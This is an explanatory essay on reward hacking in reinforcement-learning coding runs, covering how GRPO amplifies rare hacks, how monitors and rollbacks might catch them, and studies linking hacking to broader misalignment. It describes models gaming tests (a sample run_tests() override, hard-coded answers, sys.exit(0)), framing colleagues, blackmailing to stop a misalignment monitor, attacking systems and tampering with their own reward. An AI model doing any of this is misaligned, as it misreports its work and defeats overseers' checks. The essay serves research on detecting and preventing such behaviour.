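# Catching reward hacking early in reinforcement learning runs, before it generalizes

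## What is reward hacking in a coding run, and what would it mean to catch it early?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning that reward through a flaw in the task or its grading, without doing the task as its designer intended.

Reward hacking is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

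*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which covers everything the developers want but can't be measured directly, from a stand-in that a computer can calculate. Hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that score well on the stand-in but do worse on the true objective. For code, the stand-in is usually a set of unit tests, short checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. These tests cover only a narrow part of what a developer wants, although they take little compute and can look hard to fool because they give the same result every time.

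### How a coding run works

An environment is a training task together with its tools, files and automatic grading. It can be as small as one programming puzzle with a few dozen tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes larger environments that the team builds from real software changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An automated pipeline restores the software to its state before a bug was fixed and attaches a test script. The task is usable only if the script fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

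Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, offer a good example of the small kind, because they published the whole set-up. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 992 puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The training program draws 16 puzzles and turns each into a prompt.
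2. The model answers every prompt 16 times, with some randomness, so that the answers differ. Each attempt is a rollout, and a step produces 256 of them.
3. The grader extracts the code from each rollout and runs the tests on it.
4. A rollout earns 3.0 for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiles. A correct solution therefore scores 3.5, and a wrong one that compiles scores 0.5.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the better rollouts become more likely and the worse ones less so.

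The run repeats this for 400 steps, going through the full set of puzzles about six times. This produces more than 100,000 rollouts, far more than anyone will read. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals.

The adjustment in the last step needs a measure of "better". Raw reward is a poor one, since a score of 3.5 means little on a puzzle that the model nearly always solves. The method that Wong and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same prompt. Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), partly to save memory: the standard method until then trained a second model, often as large as the first, just to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The quantity it computes is the advantage:

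a = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage is how far a rollout scored above or below its group's average, in units of the group's spread. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that, with the rewards above, one rollout in a group of 16 passes the tests and the other 15 only compile. The mean reward is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the one success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 pass, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If all of them pass, or none do, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. A rare success on a hard puzzle is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a routine one on an easy puzzle, which is what a developer wants when the success is real.

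The method also restrains how much the model changes. It limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word), and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

GRPO in this form also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an answer contains a reasonable algorithm and a trick that exploits the tests, the update reinforces both, because the reward doesn't indicate which lines produced it.

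### One hack in detail

Every prompt in this environment ends with a statement that the model's solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but does not show the function. The environment's own run_tests() contains the real tests, written as statements that raise an error when an answer is wrong.

In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first. If the environment loads its tests and then runs the model's answer, any function named run_tests() in that answer takes the place of the real one. One of the puzzles asks for the median of two sorted lists, and a minimal hacked answer to it would look like this:

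```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0.0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The first function is wrong for almost any pair of lists. The second does nothing, so it never raises an error when the grader calls it, and the grader gives the same 3.5 reward as for a correct solution. If this is the only one of the 16 rollouts that "passes", its advantage is +3.9, as before.

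Such a flaw could plausibly get into a real training set. In a 2025 post, *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues presented an earlier version of the environment and pointed out that a researcher could introduce the flaw just by defining the tests in a set-up block that runs before the model's code. Ordinary programming tasks also often name the functions or files that will check the work.

Some of the model's replacement functions were more elaborate than the example above. Some checked a few cases against hard-coded answers, some printed results without comparing them to anything, and some used a helper named checkEqual that never raised an error on a mismatch.

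Confusion alone seems a poor explanation for the model's hacking. The post describes a variant in which the prompt explained that run_tests() checks cases and raises an error if any of them fails, so the model had less reason to think it was supposed to supply the tests. It still learned to overwrite the function. The hack rate after training was about 21%, against 79% with the original wording, but this was a single training run, so the size of the drop means little. The researchers also change the function's name when they evaluate the trained model, to verify_answer for instance, which rules out a memorised habit of typing "run_tests".

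Papers differ on what counts as a hack. Some rollouts solve the puzzle correctly but also overwrite the tests. Wong and colleagues put these in a separate category and don't count them as hacks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies the same loophole and does count them if the replacement function is harmful, for example because it accepts a placeholder that returns 0 or checks less than the real tests do. The hack rate is the share of rollouts at a training step that are hacks, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

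Besides overwriting the tests, a model can hard-code the examples shown in the prompt. In a rollout that Deng and colleagues show for a grid-colouring puzzle, the program returns 580986 for a five-by-five grid, which is the answer given in the problem statement, and 0 for nearly everything else. A model can also end the program before the tests run. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, deliberately left this route open in their environments, where the command sys.exit(0) stops the program with the exit code that normally signals success.

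Larger environments give a model more ways to hack the reward. The Qwen Team found rollouts in which the model searched a project's history for the fix or looked it up online. The team treats hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. A model can benefit by accident from an ordinary false positive, which comes from tests that check too little, but in a hack the model's own actions exploit the weakness.

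### What a developer can change mid-run

Most responses to a hack begin with a hack monitor, which is any detector that labels rollouts as hacked or not. It can be a fixed rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe on the internal activity of the model being trained. Once developers know that a run contains hacks, they can respond in four ways, each acting on a different part of the training loop.

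- A penalty lowers the reward of a rollout that the monitor flags, while screening leaves the flagged rollout out of the update altogether.
- Environment patching repairs or removes the task whose flaw the model is exploiting, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to do this with environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.
- Rollback discards the most recent checkpoints and resumes training from an earlier one.
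- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the hack is allowed or even wanted, then removes that instruction when the model goes into use, in the hope that the behaviour stays tied to the instruction.

Developers can combine these, and sometimes they have to. If they roll back to an earlier model without patching the flaw, that model resumes training in an environment that still rewards exploiting it.

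### Three meanings of "early"

Advice to catch hacking early sounds uncontroversial, but it can refer to three different deadlines.

The tightest deadline is to act before the hack is common. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, and "onset" has that meaning here unless another threshold is given. Wong and colleagues instead say a model is reward hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers. On hard puzzles, that can happen when well under half of the rollouts are hacks. If the model solves 20% of them honestly, a hack rate of 21% is enough. In the 200-step runs of *Steering RL Training*, hacks overtook correct answers after roughly 80 to 100 steps, so a developer aiming for this deadline had less than half the run to notice.

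A second possible deadline is the point at which the hack spreads to other behaviour. Several studies report that models which learn to cheat on code also misbehave in unrelated settings, though Golechha and colleagues found the effect inconsistent across models and tests. The spread could come later than onset, which would give developers some slack, or while hacks are still rare. The hack rate alone doesn't show when it happens, so someone has to test a series of checkpoints from the same run for other kinds of misbehaviour.

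The loosest deadline for catching reward hacking is the end of training. On this view, hacking can dominate the middle of a run without much harm, as long as the developer corrects the reward while enough steps remain for the model to unlearn the habit. Whether that is safe depends on path dependence, which is how much the order of events in training affects the trained model, beyond the effect of the final data and reward. With little path dependence, a model that hacked for 100 steps and then trained on a repaired environment should end up much like one that never hacked, but if path dependence is strong, some effects of the hacking may survive the repair.

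The safeguards developers need depend on which of these deadlines they have to meet. If only the end of training matters, they can patch the environment at any point before then and let the run continue. If they have to act before the hack spreads to other behaviour, they need to test checkpoints regularly as well as count hacks. If they have to stop the hack while it is still rare, they need a monitor that can pick out a handful of bad rollouts among hundreds, and they must be willing to interrupt a run whose reward curve still looks normal. Interrupting a small model's run wastes little computing. Deng and colleagues estimate that a full run of Qwen3-4B takes about 49 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The amount of wasted computing grows with the size of the model and with every step that passes before anyone notices the hack.

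## What evidence shows that cheating on code spreads to other misbehaviour?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind. Scott Alexander recounts the original 2025 experiment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (September 2026). Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions became harmful too. It told a bored user to try expired medications at random, and its tips for making money all involved theft and violence.

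That model learned from examples, not by reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. According to Golechha and colleagues, models that learned to hack in the environments Anthropic uses to train its real models went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests, which included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because Anthropic doesn't publish its model weights, environments or training details.

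### The UK replication

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with openly available components in March 2026. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were competitive programming problems, excluding those Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try.

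The researchers planted three flaws in the environment. A model could end the program before the tests ran, return an object built to count as equal to any answer, or add a configuration file that interferes with the test software. The models learned about these hacks in one of two ways:

- In the prompted setting, the instructions described the hacks in detail and asked the model not to use them.
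- In the synthetic-document setting, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 machine-written articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks, then on ordinary instruction-following. The prompts during reinforcement learning didn't mention the hacks.

They also trained baseline models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour even when there is nothing to exploit, so a hacking model's score is hard to interpret without this comparison.

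The team measured the spread by running Anthropic's six misalignment tests and averaging the results. The original graders had marked gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so the team replaced them with a stricter grader that counts only things like clearly evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm.

Two of the tests mattered most. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses versions of both and explains how they work. In "frame colleague", the model is a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules, and the model could fabricate a violation. In "monitor disruption", the firm is about to introduce a system for detecting misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this.

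Golechha and colleagues list these rates, in per cent, for hacking models. The prompted runs are those with the most egregious misalignment, and the document-trained runs are all those that learned to hack.

| Setting and model | Overall | Questions from the insecure-code study | Questions about alignment | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, no drift penalty | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
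| Prompted, Olmo 7B, with drift penalty | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

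The overall figure averages six tests. The four in the table account for all of it, so the other two must have scored roughly zero. In the worst run, framing the colleague makes up about five-sixths of the total. The model did this in most trials of one scenario and rarely misbehaved elsewhere, so the 12.8% isn't its rate of misbehaviour in a typical situation.

Golechha and colleagues call their result inconsistent. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack in the prompted setting, but its misalignment hardly rose above the baseline. GPT-OSS 120B's misalignment score fell significantly when a configuration mistake gave the models both the documents and the prompt, while the other three models' scores rose. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from documents alone. Olmo 7B had the highest scores in the table, but its baseline also drifted towards misalignment, so the effect of hacking is harder to isolate.

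Anthropic had reported that training on documents about hacks didn't raise misalignment by itself, but in the replication it did so in two of the four models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misbehaviour in the document-trained runs may therefore come from the documents rather than from hacking. Olmo 32B still scored significantly above its no-hack baseline, so I think it is the best evidence of spread in this setting.

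For comparison, the team also repeated the insecure-code experiment on Olmo 32B, and the model's overall misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points. Because even the standard method of producing emergent misalignment has a small effect on this model, a modest effect from reward hacking can't be taken as a failure to replicate.

With a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference copy, models more often hacked without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The researchers guess that such hacking might be closer to a memorised habit and so spread less, which could explain why the results vary. The two prompted runs of Olmo 7B in the table don't support this guess, because they used different penalties but scored almost the same.

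### Two later experiments that disagree

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect, and described two hacks in the prompt. After training, the hacking models had a hack rate of nearly 100%. The misalignment score combined the two scenarios above with eight measures from Petri, a tool that uses one language model to stage difficult conversations with the model under test and another to judge the tested model's behaviour.

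Misalignment rose in the runs that learned to hack but not in the runs that didn't. Models trained on a repaired version of the environment also ended up less misaligned than the models that hacked. The comparison uses five runs per condition, whereas Golechha and colleagues had one or two for most of their settings. The hacking models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, on a scale that isn't comparable with the UK percentages. I think this is the best open evidence that hacking itself causes the spread, although it comes from one model and one small environment.

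Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that cheating on code spread to almost no other misbehaviour in GPT-OSS 20B. They trained the model for 50 steps in hackable environments where it uses tools to complete tasks, and its hack rate on separate coding problems that can be passed only by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Egregious emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% in every model they trained, though harmful actions in simulated workplace dilemmas became slightly more common.

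Their controls show that it is easy to attribute too much misbehaviour to hacking. The team also worked with two versions of the model that they had first trained to follow a written set of rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. After training in the hackable environments, one version lied on 29.4% of a set of factual questions, up from 18.6%. But a copy trained on ordinary bug-fixing, with the tests protected against editing, reached 25.2%, so more than half of the increase appeared without any deliberate reward for hacking. In the other version, ordinary bug-fixing raised lying by more than the hackable environments did. Harmful actions rose slightly after training in the hackable environments but not after ordinary bug-fixing, so that rise probably does come from rewarding hacks.

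Llama may have changed so much more than GPT-OSS 20B partly because they are different models, but GPT-OSS 20B did misbehave in 18% of the monitor-disruption trials in the UK's prompted setting. How the model learned the hack could also matter. The UK team's prompt described the hacks and forbade them, so a model that used one was also disobeying an instruction. Khursheed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 20B no documents about hacks beforehand and left it to learn from the reward. Judging by its title, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports the same outcome for this kind of training. The amount of hacking also differed, and no one has yet varied these factors one at a time.

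### A large model trained to hack on purpose

The most alarming result comes from a much more capable model. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its statement of 31 August, describes an experiment on this possibility.

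Anthropic deliberately trained a model comparable to its large Claude Opus models on 80 real environments that either had already been hacked by a model during a training run or had been found hackable by reviewers. It then placed the trained model in simulations, some based on the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which another language model produced the results of the trained model's actions.

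The model pursued high scores even when this meant causing harm. It attacked simulated computer systems, including some belonging to third parties, and tampered with the calculation of its own reward. It also gave dangerous advice about weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long series of potentially harmful actions for the sake of a task.

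The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. But the statement gives no rates and doesn't compare the model with a copy trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, so it can't show how much of the change came from the hacks and how much from additional training to succeed at tasks. The training also concentrated on the worst environments Anthropic could find, so a production run with a few flawed tasks would presumably have a weaker effect. Anthropic adds that it doesn't consider cheating in training the sole cause of misalignment, or even of the incidents.

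### A change of character, or a response to graders?

Alexander contrasts two readings of results like these. One is that training on one bad behaviour changes the model's character in general, as it seemed to in the insecure-code experiment. The other is that the misbehaviour spreads from one graded task to others but doesn't affect the rest of the model's conduct.

He thinks Anthropic's hack-trained model fits the second reading. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to "go rogue" when someone tried to persuade it. Anthropic could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

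Alexander calls this potentially very good news, because the harm would be limited to situations that look like tests. I'm less reassured about coding, because coding agents routinely encounter automated tests in their work, and it may be hard to keep those from looking like a grader.

OpenAI's research on reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions by what it believes its grader rewards, also supports the grader-bound reading. In one example, researchers asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number but left a visible note suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

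The post *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports a related effect in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The experimenters found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates prompts promising automatic grading from prompts promising human evaluation. Pushing the model along this direction changed how often it hacked rewards, stated falsehoods and took violent actions. The experimenters say they aren't sure how to interpret this. If the result holds up, a model's belief about how it will be graded could cause misbehaviour unrelated to scoring well.

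Evidence from inside a model also supports the change-of-character reading. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that emergent misalignment also arises when reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. It also identified "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o, which are patterns of internal activity that become stronger in emergently misaligned models. The model behaved worse when researchers strengthened the most influential feature and better when they suppressed it. Some misaligned reasoning models wrote that they had a "bad boy persona".

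Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its results. They then taught the model to hack, and it became significantly more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. This, too, suggests that what spreads from hacking depends partly on the character the model has learned to associate with it.

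The UK results also don't fit well with the idea that models misbehave only to score well with a grader. The most common misbehaviour in the Olmo models was framing a colleague, which earns no marks from a visible grader. When Golechha and colleagues added hints of an evaluation to the prompt, an Olmo 32B model that had learned to hack misbehaved less, which is roughly the opposite of what Alexander describes for Opus. They tested only two models this way, and the changes were small. A model may also respond differently to an evaluation of its ethics than to a grader that counts passed tests.

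Everyday use gives weaker evidence. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the models behind the summer's hacking reports don't try to cheat or hack in his daily work. He distinguishes reflexes, such as an annoying turn of phrase that persists whatever the user says, from the pursuit of reward, which adapts to obstacles. He thinks the bad habits users normally see are reflexes, while the pursuit of reward appears when a situation looks graded.

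A commenter objected that models reward hack fairly regularly in ordinary coding. Nostalgebraist accepted that this was plausible but said it was consistent with his argument, since he claimed only that the behaviour depends on context. This limited claim is less likely to be wrong, but it is also harder to refute. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that the type of grader matters, according to Astral Codex Ten. A model can exploit an automatic check directly, but it can only flatter or sway a grader that uses a looser rubric, and it may treat human users more like that kind of grader.

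The two readings can also be combined. *RL creates split personas* (2026) proposes that a heavily trained model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. The change of character would then be real but depend on the situation. The post offers no new experiments, and its author says the idea is far from proven. I find it the most natural way to reconcile a hack-trained Opus that still refuses ordinary harmful requests with an Olmo model that frames its colleague. But the difference could also arise because an Opus-class model has probably had much more alignment training.

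### Misbehaviour with other causes

Some misbehaviour that looks like the product of hacking has a different origin. Before the hack-training experiment, Anthropic studied why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. One suspicion was that misaligned rewards during training had encouraged the blackmail.

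Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the research, that the main cause was instead behaviour learned in pretraining that safety training had failed to override. The model had learned from human writing how an AI in a dramatic story tends to behave. Almost all of the safety training consisted of chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

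Several experiments support this conclusion. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories didn't resemble the tests. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training also reduced it, even though the tasks never required the tools. These improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show how training on hackable coding tasks would have affected them.

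This matters for the replications because monitor disruption is a variant of the same blackmail scenario. A model can score badly on it without having hacked a test, so measuring the effect of hacking requires a comparison with no-hack runs.

When Anthropic investigated the summer's incidents, it searched the training of its production models for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's tendency to explain away signs that it was attacking real systems. It found examples of this biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more frequent as the runs went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. The models in those incidents never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given, which looks more like reckless pursuit of a task than the general malice of the insecure-code model.

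## How does a rare hack take over a run, and how much warning is there?

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite the tests in only 0.09% of rollouts in the LeetCode environment, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. After 200 steps of training with no monitor, the model hacked on about 79% of the evaluation puzzles, and on another 14% it overwrote the tests but also gave a correct solution. GRPO's scoring rule helps explain how so few early attempts could have such a large effect.

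### The arithmetic of amplification

*SPPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, reduces the GRPO advantage to a short formula for tasks that a rollout either passes or fails. If a share p of the group passes, each passing rollout gets an advantage of

√((1 − p) / p)

and each failing rollout gets −√(p / (1 − p)). The half point for code that compiles makes no difference as long as every rollout in the group compiles.

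Suppose that exactly one rollout in a group of 16 is a hack. Its advantage depends on how many of the other 15 solve the puzzle honestly:

| Honest solutions | Advantage of the hack | Hack's share of the positive reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | all of it |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1/9 |
| 15 | 0 | none |

Hard puzzles therefore reinforce hacking in two ways. The hack gets a much larger advantage when nothing else in the group passes, and there are no honest solutions to reinforce instead. A group of 16 failures teaches the model nothing, so training on a puzzle beyond the model's ability can only teach it to cheat.

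The method is designed to produce this amplification. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with pass/fail rewards settles at a higher probability of success than the starting model had. The proof defines success as receiving the reward, so the result applies equally to a hack that receives it.

The formula also shows how the push towards hacking changes as a hack spreads. When hacks are rare, each one has a large advantage, but there are few of them. If only hacks pass, the average push across the group is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the hack rate. This is about 0.03 at a hack rate of 0.1%, 0.1 at 1% and 0.3 at 10%, and it peaks at 0.5 when half the rollouts hack. Once all 16 rollouts hack, the push disappears, but the reward doesn't move the model back towards honest solutions either.

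### What happens when nobody intervenes

In their later, 400-step runs, Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with the puzzles in a different order each time. On the standard set of puzzles, hacking took over in all ten unmonitored runs. They put the model's honest solve rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out. At that rate, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average, less than half the 3.5 that a successful hack earns.

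The researchers also tested the effect of difficulty, using three sets of 992 puzzles. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard (standard) set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. On the easy set, only six of ten unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, and the takeover came about 70 steps later on average than on the hard set. The researchers continued those runs to 800 steps to check whether the easy puzzles had only delayed hacking, but hack rates hardly changed.

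Another of their experiments kept the same puzzles but rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed, so partly correct programs got some reward. This raised the average reward in a group, so the first 50 hacks stood out less and got smaller advantages. The first hack appeared no later than before, but hacking took longer to spread. The delay was not statistically significant, though, and the final hack rates were about the same.

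Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, provide stronger evidence that a shortage of honest reward drives the takeover. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with the same reward and permission to rewrite the test function. The runs went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds for both models:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of them failed. The replacement tests still made real checks, which the model's own wrong solutions couldn't pass.
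- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could never fail. Hacking dominated the rest of training.

Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner with lower caps. This is a cleaner test than switching to easier problems because it changes how much reward the model can get from correct solutions without changing the tasks. When they did use easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did.

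A hack can take over faster when the intended task is either too hard or too easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments where a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts under rules such as "use no commas". The reward included a hidden bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. When the visible reward required the model to pass every check at once, which it almost never did, half of its responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. This took 47 steps with a single easy check that the model always passed, and 77 steps with seven checks and a visible reward proportional to the number passed.

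The hack took over most slowly when the model could keep earning more by doing the task better. One attempt to block the hack backfired for the same reason. The experimenters added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the rule made the whole task harder and the model used the word even more.

The result for easy tasks probably doesn't carry over to the LeetCode environment. Prime Intellect's hidden reward was added to the task reward, so a model that already passed every check could still gain by hacking. In the LeetCode environment, a hack earns the same reward as a correct solution, so a model gains nothing by hacking a puzzle it can already solve.

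### How many steps an alarm leaves

A rough calculation shows how the timing of an alarm affects the time left to respond. Suppose, as an illustration not fitted to any run, that the hack rate p starts at 0.09% and its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by 0.1 at every step. On the log-odds scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is about as big a move as going from 1% to 10%. The hack rate would pass 1% at about step 24, 10% at about step 48 and 50% at about step 70.

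Steady growth is probably too generous an assumption. GRPO's average push toward hacking is weak while hacks are rare and strongest when the hack rate p is 50%, so a second version of the calculation makes the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). It keeps the total at 70 steps so that the two versions can be compared.

| Hack rate when the alarm sounds | Expected hacks among 256 rollouts | Steps left before 50%, steady growth | Steps left before 50%, accelerating growth |
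|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.2 | 70 | 70 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 46 | 21 |
| 10% | 26 | 22 | 6 |

If the hack grows steadily, an alarm that triggers when it appears in 1% of rollouts gives about 46 steps of warning, and an alarm at 10% gives about 22. If growth accelerates, an alarm at 10% gives almost no warning. But an alarm at 1% is much harder to build because it has to respond to only two or three hacks per step. At that level, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts would produce about as many false flags as true ones.

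There is also little evidence early on in the steady version. The run has produced only about 23 hacks among some 6,000 rollouts when the hack rate reaches 1%, compared with nearly 1,800 hacks by the time the rate reaches 50%.

Prime Intellect's data fit the accelerating version better. In its runs, the share of responses containing the hack word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. The variation in hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word. That range is close to the share at which the formula predicts the strongest push.

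The company also compared words of different rarity, each in its own run with a prompt asking for a story about an ancient forest. The last column below converts its results into the average rise in log-odds per step:

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to reach 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
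| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The 0.1 in the illustration falls within this range. Rarer words had further to climb and also rose more slowly per step, as would happen with a slow search followed by a fast climb. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to take off if the model ever produces it. The evidence for this is thin at the lowest starting rates. All the starting rates in the table are consistent with counts from 640 responses, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once. Also, a word that can be slipped into any story is easier to learn than a trick that replaces a test function.

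Besides counting hacks, developers may be able to get a warning by asking the model which solutions the tests would accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with three loopholes in the tests. They showed each checkpoint the same set of finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and, if a wrong solution would pass, why. Two other language models scored the answers. The scores rose before sustained hacking began, and heavy hacking tended to follow checkpoints that hacked little but scored high.

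Test scores were a later and less specific sign in the same experiment. The model's score on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its score on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. A developer who saw only the flawed tests would think the run was going well.

### Forecasting onset before the run

A developer who knew roughly when hacking would take over could plan how long to train and when to watch most closely. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict this. Their data come from 325 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, covering 33 combinations of model, puzzle order, learning rate and other settings, which they call recipes. The runs produced more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 hours of A100 computing.

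SimHack doesn't simulate the model's weights. For each training puzzle it keeps three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. These make up the behaviour state, S, which it first estimates by sampling from the untrained model. Each simulated step then works as follows:

1. The simulator takes the puzzles that the recipe schedules for that step and draws random outcomes from their current probabilities.
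2. It weights each outcome by how its reward compares with the rest of its group, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for every puzzle, including those that weren't drawn.

In simplified form, the update is

next S ∝ α(B) × S + β(B)

where B is the batch of outcomes just drawn. The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies that a puzzle already has. The β term adds new ones, which is how a hack on one puzzle can raise the chance of hacking on another. SimHack learns both from a few completed runs. In practice it applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over several steps.

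For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict onset (a hack rate of 50%) for eight recipes on the larger model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the recipes. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

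Onset is so unpredictable that five real runs are a poor guide to when hacking will start in the next five, even with exactly the same recipe. A developer who has seen one run hack at step 90 shouldn't count on 90 safe steps next time.

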